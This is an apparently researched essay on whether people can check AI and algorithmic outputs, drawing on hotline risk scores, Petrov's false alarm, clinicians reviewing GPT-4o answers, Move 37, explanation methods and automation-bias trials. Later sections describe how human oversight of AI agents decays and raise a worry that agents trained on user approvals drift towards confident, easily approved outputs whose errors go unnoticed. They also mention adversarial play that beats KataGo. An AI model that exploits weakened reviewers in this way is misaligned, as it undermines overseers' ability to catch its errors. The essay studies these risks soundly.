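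The staff of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The score reflected the risk that the authorities would remove a child from the home or that somebody would report the child again. If the removal risk alone scored 18 or more, the program labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wanted to decline it needed a supervisor's approval. The program didn't explain the score or show its inputs, but the workers had the information from the call and could open the county's records themselves.

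The fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the true values, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. Most of the scores on screen were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the program should have shown and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the recalculated scores.

Workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

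Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 34% of all the reports that carried the mandatory label, and 43% of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode the label more often when it was wrong, but still followed it in most of those cases.

This pattern is not good evidence that the workers detected the errors, because someone who ignored the score and listened carefully to the call would produce much the same one. The workers did not ignore the score altogether, since they investigated 71% of the reports that merited the mandatory label after the program arrived, up from 58% before. But De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the program had displayed its inputs, which implies that they corrected for many wrong scores without realising that the program was faulty.

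The benchmark is also another score from the same program, so it can be wrong about the children. Some independent evidence supports the workers' choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families the workers turned away.

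De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons for the good result: the workers could consult the original records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

A later experiment suggests how much the independent information matters. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients each, whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The label was meaningless, because whichever label they had, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat.

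The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled as sensitive to it and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. Following the label distorted their evidence, because they treated fewer patients in the second group and so saw fewer recoveries there. In a second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, but the physicians again trusted the label and failed to realise that the drug was useless.

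Unlike the hotline workers, these physicians had no file to read or caller to listen to, so they could detect the false label only by comparing recovery rates over dozens of patients. The two tasks differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but it seems much easier to correct a machine using separate information about the case at hand than using a record of its results that builds up slowly.

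### Five missiles

Some outputs are possible but make no sense. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning system, when it reported that the United States had launched five missiles, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, and tensions were high. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command.

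Petrov judged the alert to be a false alarm. An account published by the National Security Archive quotes his reason: "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles." Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he doubted the satellite technology, and that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The lack of a radar signal was weak evidence at first, because the radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. Petrov could not relax until about 23 minutes had passed and any real missiles would have hit.

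He did not need to understand Oko's software to do this. He compared its output with what he knew about nuclear strategy (roughly the third question), considered the system's short record (the second), and looked to a second source (the fourth). A satellite did turn out to be at fault.

But one success is very little evidence of how reliable such judgements are. An officer who caught only one false alarm in 20 would still have had a 5% chance of catching this one. The case provides no information about the false-override rate, since there was no real attack for Petrov to dismiss. His main argument also relied on an assumption about how the Americans would begin a war. An accidental or deliberately limited launch could have looked just like what he saw, and an officer who dismissed a real one for the same sensible-sounding reason would have been disastrously wrong.

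### Errors that give no sign

The five questions do little to catch plausible errors. A wrong answer to a medical question may concern the right patient, fall within the system's usual work, be possible and contradict nothing in the file. To reject it, the doctor has to be more accurate than the machine on that medical point.

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested this with 137 trainee general practitioners in China. They judged the language model GPT-4o's answers to medical examination questions. Half of the answers were sound and half were flawed. The median trainee correctly rejected 26% of the flawed answers and failed to recognise 14% of the sound ones. The trainees' average sensitivity (d′) was 0.39, compared with 2.33 for the hypothetical supervisor in the previous section.

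At those rates, the trainees would be a poor check on GPT-4o. Its answers or explanations were flawed for 87 of the 386 examination questions, or about 23%. With that share of flawed answers, trainees reviewing 1,000 answers would reject about 59 flawed ones and 108 sound ones. They might set a different threshold for rejecting answers if they knew that most were sound, but they were so poor at telling flawed answers from sound ones that no threshold would help much. GPT-4o did worst on the clinical cases, getting 57% right, and the trainees were also least accurate when judging those.

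The physician Sam Ashoo (2026) reports a still lower detection rate in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, citing a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. In that study, junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. Ashoo cautions that the encounters were simulated and that experienced doctors may do better.

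Ashoo also explains why checking is hard by dividing it into three steps. The doctor must confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the machine attributes to them, that the machine has interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits this patient. The first step is easy, and it is enough to expose an invented court citation in a lawyer's brief. The third can require the doctor to rebuild the whole argument, in which case the machine saves little work.

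Omissions are especially hard to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes missing information as harder to detect than invented information. But the evidence is mixed. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each kind of error planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

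People do better when they search for gaps deliberately. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to highlight important content that AI summaries had left out. Unaided, they found 50.4% of it. When software also marked likely omissions, the clinicians and the software together found 79.0%, and each review still took about 11 minutes. The clinicians' own share rose to 60.3%, but that increase could be due to chance.

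Fox and colleagues found a way to make omissions easier to detect, though they tested it on AI checkers rather than people. When asked whether anything was missing from a note, the checkers performed little better than chance. Two methods that listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note detected 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes. A doctor could try this by writing down the essential facts before opening the machine's summary.

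Doctors can check some kinds of machine output well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because a misheard word often stands out to someone who knows what the speaker said or meant. The trainees judging GPT-4o's examination answers had no separate knowledge of this kind to check them against.

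## Acting on a better answer that comes without a usable explanation

A right answer can look wrong to the person checking it, especially when the machine is better at the task than they are. The supervisor then has to decide whether to act on an answer that seems mistaken and comes with no explanation they can use.

### Move 37

The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's. Players knew the move well but normally played it closer to the edge.

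DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a mistake. A Go player who replied to the online post *What was so great about Move 37* says that during the live broadcast, the commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that whoever entered the moves had clicked on the wrong point. AlphaGo won the game, and Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

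The move mattered less to the game than its reputation suggests. Hassabis calls it decisive, but the main developer of KataGo, a newer and stronger Go program, disagrees in another reply to the same post. According to that developer, modern programs rate it as a good move, but they rate some alternatives about as highly and the position about the same before and after it. In a 2019 analysis of the game, AI Sensei found that KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same move. So the experts mistook a good move for a blunder, even if it was not uniquely brilliant.

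An example with invented numbers shows why their disapproval was weak evidence. A commentator dislikes half of all bad moves and 5% of good ones. If a fellow professional plays a bad move 20% of the time, a move the commentator dislikes has about a 71% chance of being bad. If a machine plays a bad move only 2% of the time, the chance is about 17%. It falls to about 9% if the machine's style is so unfamiliar that the commentator dislikes 10% of its good moves. The break-even rule treated the supervisor's false-override rate as fixed, but that rate may well rise as a machine improves, because a better machine departs more often from what experts have learned to expect.

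Weak evidence still counts, and AlphaGo did make mistakes. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), Lee played a brilliant move 78 in the fourth game, AlphaGo responded with a mistake, and Lee won. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake, but Hassabis left open whether it was one.

Even programs much stronger than people have weaknesses that people can see. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program that researchers trained to beat KataGo. The program played so badly at first that by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. Then the program set a trap that a human would easily have seen and avoided, and KataGo's position collapsed.

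A spectator who objected in that game could have shown the danger by playing out the next few moves. The commentators on move 37 had only a rule of thumb about where shoulder hits belong, which came from centuries of games between players weaker than AlphaGo. The radiologist who dismissed a marked piece of bone could, like the spectator, demonstrate the objection, because a colleague could look at the scan and confirm that it was bone. An objection to a stronger machine deserves much more weight when the person can demonstrate it than when the machine's answer merely goes against good practice.

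### Answers that carry their own proof

If a supervisor's impression counts for so little, they need another way to check the answer. Sometimes they can verify it directly. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a maze. Finding the way out may take a long search, but if a machine draws a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Computer scientists know many problems of this kind. One is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour every point of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. With 100 points there are 3^100 possible colourings, and every known method can take exponentially long. But a person can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once.

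By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication, to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The conjecture was that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the formulas' rates of change, is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can always undo the map.

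A reader can check such a counterexample without knowing how the model arrived at it. They multiply out the determinant and confirm that everything cancels except a constant. Then they confirm that the map gives the same result for two different lists of numbers, which means no formula can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

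Long proofs take more work to check, but software can do most of it. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, writes proofs in a formal language, so a program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. Someone must still make sure that the formal statement matches what they wanted to prove, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

With answers like these, the supervisor should check every one rather than reject any on a hunch. A machine can then be useful even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and are right 80% and 50% of the time. They use a machine that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let them tell when it is right. They accept its answer when it is right and otherwise do the task themselves, so Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1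 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's to 55%.

An answer can fail a check and still be right. If a machine reports that a maze has a way out but draws a path through a wall, there may still be another path that works. If it reports that there is no way out, it cannot prove this by drawing a path.

### Designs that engineers can test

Other answers come without a proof, but people can test them before relying on them. In a December 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and its collaborators described an AI method for designing parts of wireless chips. Engineers usually build such circuits from standard shapes whose behaviour they understand. The program instead works backwards from the behaviour the engineer wants and produces irregular patterns of metal that look almost random. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand these shapes,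 but that the shapes can work better than conventional ones.

Engineers can find out whether the chip works without understanding the pattern, by simulating the chip, manufacturing a sample and measuring the signal. Before testing, they should write down what the chip has to achieve and under which conditions, so that they are not tempted to relax these requirements after a disappointing result. Human designers are also still needed because, as Sengupta acknowledges, the program makes mistakes that they have to correct.

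A string of successful tests also limits how often something is likely to fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 successes and no failures, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, below about 0.1%. This holds only if the tests resemble actual use, so 300 tests of a chip at room temperature reveal little about how often it will fail inside a hot phone.

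A chip is an easy case because every copy has the same design, so apart from manufacturing faults, one round of testing covers them all. A diagnostic system gives a new answer for each patient. A hospital can test the system beforehand, but this shows only how often such answers are right, not whether the mark on this mammogram is a tumour. Sometimes a separate test can settle that. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer before a surgeon removes it, so a radiologist who doubts the machine's mark can often order more evidence instead of overruling it. A patient who may be healthy then has to go through the needle, the wait and the worry.

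### Outcomes that come late or never

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If it grants the loan, it will find out, but perhaps only years later. Its repayment records therefore cover only the people it accepted, and even an excellent record does not show that the refusals were right. The bail judges' mistakes were hard to see for the same reason, until researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones.

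A loan officer can check whether the system used the right income and whether the applicant has explained an old debt. If everything is in order, only the prediction itself is left to check, and the officer is probably worse at predicting than the machine.

The bank can learn more than the officer can. It could grant loans to a random sample of applicants whom the system would narrowly refuse. If the system predicted that 25% of them would default and only 20 out of 200 did, the bank would know that it had been turning away good customers. It would lose money on some of these loans. A hospital could not leave a random sample of suspected cancers untreated to test its system in the same way.

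Move 37 is another such case. Nobody could wait for the end of the game before judging the move, and the win did not prove that it was good, since a player can win despite a bad move. The best evidence came later from other programs. Loan officers and doctors can also check a decision against a second system, but this helps less if both systems learned from the same data in the same way, because they may make the same mistakes.

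When nobody can check the answer, the supervisor has to go by track records. Fok and Weld compare two ways of judging the decision to follow or reject the machine. "Outcome-graded" reliance is appropriate if the person follows the machine when it turns out to be right and rejects it when it turns out to be wrong. "Strategy-graded" reliance is appropriate if the person goes with their own answer or the machine's, whichever was more likely to be right given what they knew. Someone who is right 60% of the time and follows a machine that is right 99.999% of the time has used the right strategy, even when the machine turns out to be wrong.

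Fok and Weld's standard seems right for a supervisor, who has to choose before the outcome is known. But a supervisor who always defers to the machine because it has the better record can never do better than the machine alone. To improve on its results, the supervisor has to know where the machine is weak. Experienced photographers, for example, let a camera set the exposure automatically but override it in snow, where it often goes wrong.

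### The dispute over accuracy and explanation

The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long relied on treatments because of their record, without knowing why they work, though many people are uneasy about following a machine on that basis, especially in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and scientists are still unsure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Treatments that should have worked in theory have also repeatedly failed in trials. London concludes that doctors should not give up accuracy to get explanations, and should instead demand careful testing of each system for a clearly defined task.

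Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's result if the process that produced it is reliable. Signs of reliability include formal testing, stable results under varying conditions, a history of successful use and the judgement of experts in the field. They doubt that transparency can replace these, because a program that explains another program must itself be justified. But they do not think a reliable result settles what to do. A correct prognosis, for instance, leaves open whether the patient wants the treatment.

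Both positions face the difficulty that a system can be reliable at a task subtly different from the one that matters. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of its models had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers noticed the problem because the model consisted of readable rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network trained on the same data because it might have had the same flaw, and others like it, that they couldn't see.

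The comparison with aspirin depends on how the system was tested. Researchers gave aspirin to patients in trials and measured what happened. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening in much the same way, and London's argument supports relying on a system with that kind of evidence. The argument gives much less support to relying on a system whose predictions have only been shown to match old records, as the pneumonia network's were.

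The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read. She objects to "post hoc" explanations, which a second program produces after the first has given its answer. One popular method, LIME, makes many slight changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the pattern. It might then list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the reasons for a diagnosis of flu. But any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one, as Peters quotes Rudin, "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original.

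Peters gives an example of how this can mislead. If age and ethnicity are correlated in a set of criminal records, an explanation program could report that a system rated someone as dangerous because of their age when the system had actually used ethnicity. The explanation would often predict the system's output correctly, so a judge who relied on it would have little reason to suspect it was false.

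Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she describes a short list of rules that used only age, sex and previous offences, yet predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret. A defendant's lawyer could apply such rules by hand and notice if a clerk had entered the wrong number of offences.

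If a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, there is hardly any reason to prefer the opaque one. The disagreement is about tasks where the readable model is less accurate, which may include reading images. Which one leads to fewer errors then depends on the supervisor. Suppose an opaque system is wrong in 2% of cases and a readable one in 3%, so that in 10,000 cases they make 200 and 300 errors. Even a supervisor who never overturned a right answer would have to correct a third of the readable model's errors to match the opaque system working alone. A supervisor who overturned 0.5% of the right answers would have to correct about half.

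There is little evidence that readability helps supervisors this much. Fok and Weld cite two studies that compared readable models with opaque models accompanied by explanations, and neither found a significant difference in how well people decided. Rudin's case is stronger where the reader has time and a specific purpose, like the lawyer checking the number of offences or the researchers who found the rule about asthma.

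Her opponents can also reply that human experts are just as opaque. Peters answers that people tend to act in line with the reasons they give, and he cites follow-ups to the experiment with the swapped photographs. When the participants later chose between the same faces again, they kept picking the one they had defended over the one they had originally preferred. In a similar experiment on political opinions, people who had been tricked into defending the opposite view still leaned towards it a week later, especially if they had given reasons. Although invented, the reasons became a fairly good guide to what the person would do next.

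Peters adds that it is often possible to trace how an expert's intuition developed. A doctor learns rules from teachers who can defend them, applies them under criticism, and eventually follows them without thinking. He acknowledges that the same process can pass on prejudices. He also knew of no study that had tested whether people's explanations predict their decisions better than AI explanations predict a machine's.

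Being able to hold a colleague to their reasons does not make their answer better than a machine's, and it does not make up for the extra errors if the colleague is wrong more often. Reasons may still matter as a condition of holding somebody responsible, but that is a separate issue from which answer is better.

Peters worries about machines that imitate human explanations. People may trust a program's fluent explanation because they assume, as they would with a doctor, that the speaker will stand by it.

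### When explanations help

Fok and Weld reviewed experiments in which people received a machine's recommendation with an explanation. They argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify. Whether an explanation shows how the machine really worked matters much less.

They illustrate this with two explanations that both highlight words in a text. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, a machine answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can see at once that the answer is right. Asked whether a film review is positive, another machine answers yes and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to check the answer, and someone who trusts the highlighting will wrongly conclude that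 the review is positive.

The review covers 29 experimental tasks. Fok and Weld classified 24 of them as tasks where the explanation did not let people verify the machine's answer. In 21 of those, people working with the machine did not outperform the better of the two working alone. They did in the other three, but it was unclear whether the explanations had helped, because people did as well without them in at least some of those experiments. In the remaining five tasks, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and person and machine together outperformed either alone every time.

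The pattern is clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, to make sense of existing results. The five successes are also few, and they came from solving mazes and answering questions rather than from hospitals or courts. The theory's best support is probably that it explains why the usual explanations fail. A list of the factors that weighed most in a prediction of reoffending may be perfectly accurate, but it gives a judge nothing to check to find out whether this defendant will reoffend.

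They expect explanations to expose errors only occasionally, because a machine can reach a wrong answer for a reason that sounds credible, or a right answer for a bad reason. In the second case, a supervisor who notices the bad reason may throw out the right answer. Even a supervisor who doesn't throw it out has to solve the problem from scratch.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) reports a large trial of whether explanations protect doctors from a faulty AI model. Clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. Each clinician saw six AI predictions, with or without images showing which parts of the scan had influenced the model. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The standard model with explanations raised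 diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided performance. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the loss.

The failure is notable because the explanations showed the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted features that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the image had good reason to ignore the prediction. Some may not have understood it. Others may have realised that the system was relying on irrelevant features but still not known what was wrong with the patient. The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but it undermines the idea that a hospital can make a biased system safe just by adding explanations.

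Explanations seem to add little when the system is reliable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The last gain was small enough to be due to chance. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

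People may like explanations that don't help them. In a survey covered by the same review, 97 clinicians rated one type of heat map as understandable and trustworthy, but the survey did not test whether it improved their decisions. Another study randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanation formats. The best-rated was the "counterfactual", an altered version of the image that would have led the machine to a different answer. Participants found it clearer and more satisfying, and trusted it more. However, they were not medical experts, and greater trust helps only when the machine is right. Only eight of the studies in the review, or 15.7%, had a low risk of bias.

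A hospital choosing between formats should therefore ask what each one lets a doctor check. A summary that links every statement to the relevant line of the patient's record lets the doctor check each statement. A mark on a mammogram allows a partial check, since it shows the radiologist where to look but not why the spot is suspicious. Fok and Weld also mention systems that present evidence for and against several diagnoses instead of recommending one. This keeps the doctor thinking, but it takes more time and effort.

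### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Explanations are meant to help with one decision. A slower approach is to teach the supervisor some of what the machine has learned, so that fewer of its right answers look wrong. Researchers have tried this in chess with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that was given only the rules and learned the game by playing against itself.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the program's neural network, although it had never seen a human game. In a later paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

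They began with pairs of continuations from the same position, one that AlphaZero preferred and one that it had considered and rated lower. At every move, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, z. The researchers searched for another list, v, that gives the preferred continuation a higher score at each step:

v · z(preferred) > v · z(rejected)

Here the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Among the lists that worked, the method favoured those with few nonzero entries, to isolate one idea instead of a mixture. Each such list represented a candidate concept.

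The researchers then discarded most of the concepts they had found. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system, which did not yet have the concept, to play similar positions better, and if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from those of human grandmasters. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are lined up against Black's weakened king, and most strong players would capture a pawn or piece on that side and press the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Like move 37, it goes against what good players have learned to do.

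Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, first tried such puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples of the same concepts and tried new puzzles. They found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans behind them.

The study had only four players, and their improvement could partly reflect practice at this kind of puzzle. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the players later won more games. Still, they had very little left to learn from other humans, so even a modest gain is interesting.

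They recovered only part of a reason. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying, and they describe the one behind the queen's retreat only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. Instead of explaining the concepts in words, they gave the grandmasters examples and relied on the players' exceptional ability to pick up patterns. In chess, a learner can also get immediate answers from a reliable teacher. The breast radiologists, who often never learned whether a marked spot was cancer, would have had much less to learn from.

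Human concepts may also be limited in what they can capture. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human–AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which account for its superior play.

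KataGo's main developer doubts that anyone could usefully explain move 37 in words, because the move depends on a feeling for which positions will turn out well 50 or 100 moves later. Professionals who would consider the move today have probably acquired that feeling by practising with strong programs. Similar practice might teach a doctor to stop overruling a machine's strange but correct answers, but the doctor would still have no explanation to record in the patient's file.

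## Keeping the reviewer attentive and testing whether errors are caught

A supervisor who learns to trust a machine's strange answers may also stop checking its ordinary ones. Suppose a hospital measures what share of the software's errors its radiologists catch when it introduces a system. A year later, the same radiologists using the same software may catch a much smaller share.

### How a check decays

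A reviewer's attention starts to decay during long runs of correct outputs. Suppose a machine is wrong in 0.2% of cases. A radiologist who sees 100 patients a day, roughly the workload at the American hospital, will meet one error every five working days on average. If she skips a check, nothing goes wrong 499 times out of 500, and she may never hear about the one time it does, so she comes to see checking as a waste of time.

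The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Having other tasks makes this worse, because reviewers turn to them when the machine seems dependable enough not to need their attention.

When errors are rare, supervisors also demand stronger evidence before they object, which is sensible up to a point. But a supervisor who has stopped looking closely also becomes worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and changing how much evidence they require can't make up for that.

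When work piles up, the easiest way for reviewers to save time is to check less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or running other software. The agent keeps asking for permission, and users eventually grant it without paying close attention. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan, or that code is correct because it passes its automated tests.

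Finally, supervisors who no longer do the task themselves lose the skill they would need to object. Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". Once that skill is lost, trying harder doesn't help much.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan. The agent then produces more of these, and its errors become harder to notice. The worry is reasonable, but they have not measured the effect.

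### Better machines and weaker checks

Bainbridge noted the irony that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. The system handles the easy cases and leaves the operator with the rare, difficult ones, for which they are now badly prepared. People also tend to notice more of a machine's failures when it is unreliable, because they watch it more closely. On this argument, the most dangerous machine is reliable enough to win people's trust but not reliable enough to run unchecked. The lack of supervision hardly matters once a machine fails as rarely as an automatic gearbox.

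Weaker control does not always mean worse results, though. Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases and its supervisor catches half of the 200 errors, so 100 get through. The vendor then cuts the error rate to 1.5%, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, so 120 get through. If the vendor had instead cut the error rate to 0.2%, only 20 errors would have got through even if the supervisor had caught none. The danger therefore comes mainly from modest improvements that make people trust the machine much more.

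An institution can also avoid asking people to watch a dependable machine. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidents, designed a program that could accept simple claims but not reject any. It passed the rest to staff, who decided claims that needed judgment instead of approving a long series of obvious ones.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas people supervising an agent have to authorise actions while a complicated plan is already under way. Another problem with the objection is that people learn how far to trust something by finding out when it was wrong, and many supervisors never find out.

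A second objection is that supervision will become unnecessary as developers train AI systems to do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this training often relies on human ratings, and that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. This is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of quality, but it does not show that AI systems must remain unreliable enough to need a supervisor.

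### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can test whether people follow wrong advice by deliberately giving them some. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

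| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez (2026) cautions in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that these figures do not carry over directly to practice. The researchers invented the system's suggestions and made far more of them wrong than a system in clinical use would, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions only with right ones, so it cannot show how many of the same images the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion.

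A smaller experiment included that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that their gaze paused slightly less often and more briefly on these cases, but the differences seem too small to explain the drop. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

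In the 14 healthy cases where the tool had marked a false spot, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it, so they were not simply following its marks. Both changes could mean that readers had become more reluctant to call women back.

Software can make radiologists miss some cancers they would otherwise have found and still help them find a larger number of others. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI found more cancers than ordinary screening.

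*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

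The physicians who received the errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. But everyone used the chatbot, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Sánchez points out that the trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

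### Bad advice or bias towards machines

People can follow bad advice without any special bias towards its source, so these results don't necessarily show that they trust machines too much. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

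Trusting an adviser can also be reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. By the method used earlier for testing chips, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. That was only modest evidence that the system was good, but nobody had told the radiologists that the next suggestions would be worse.

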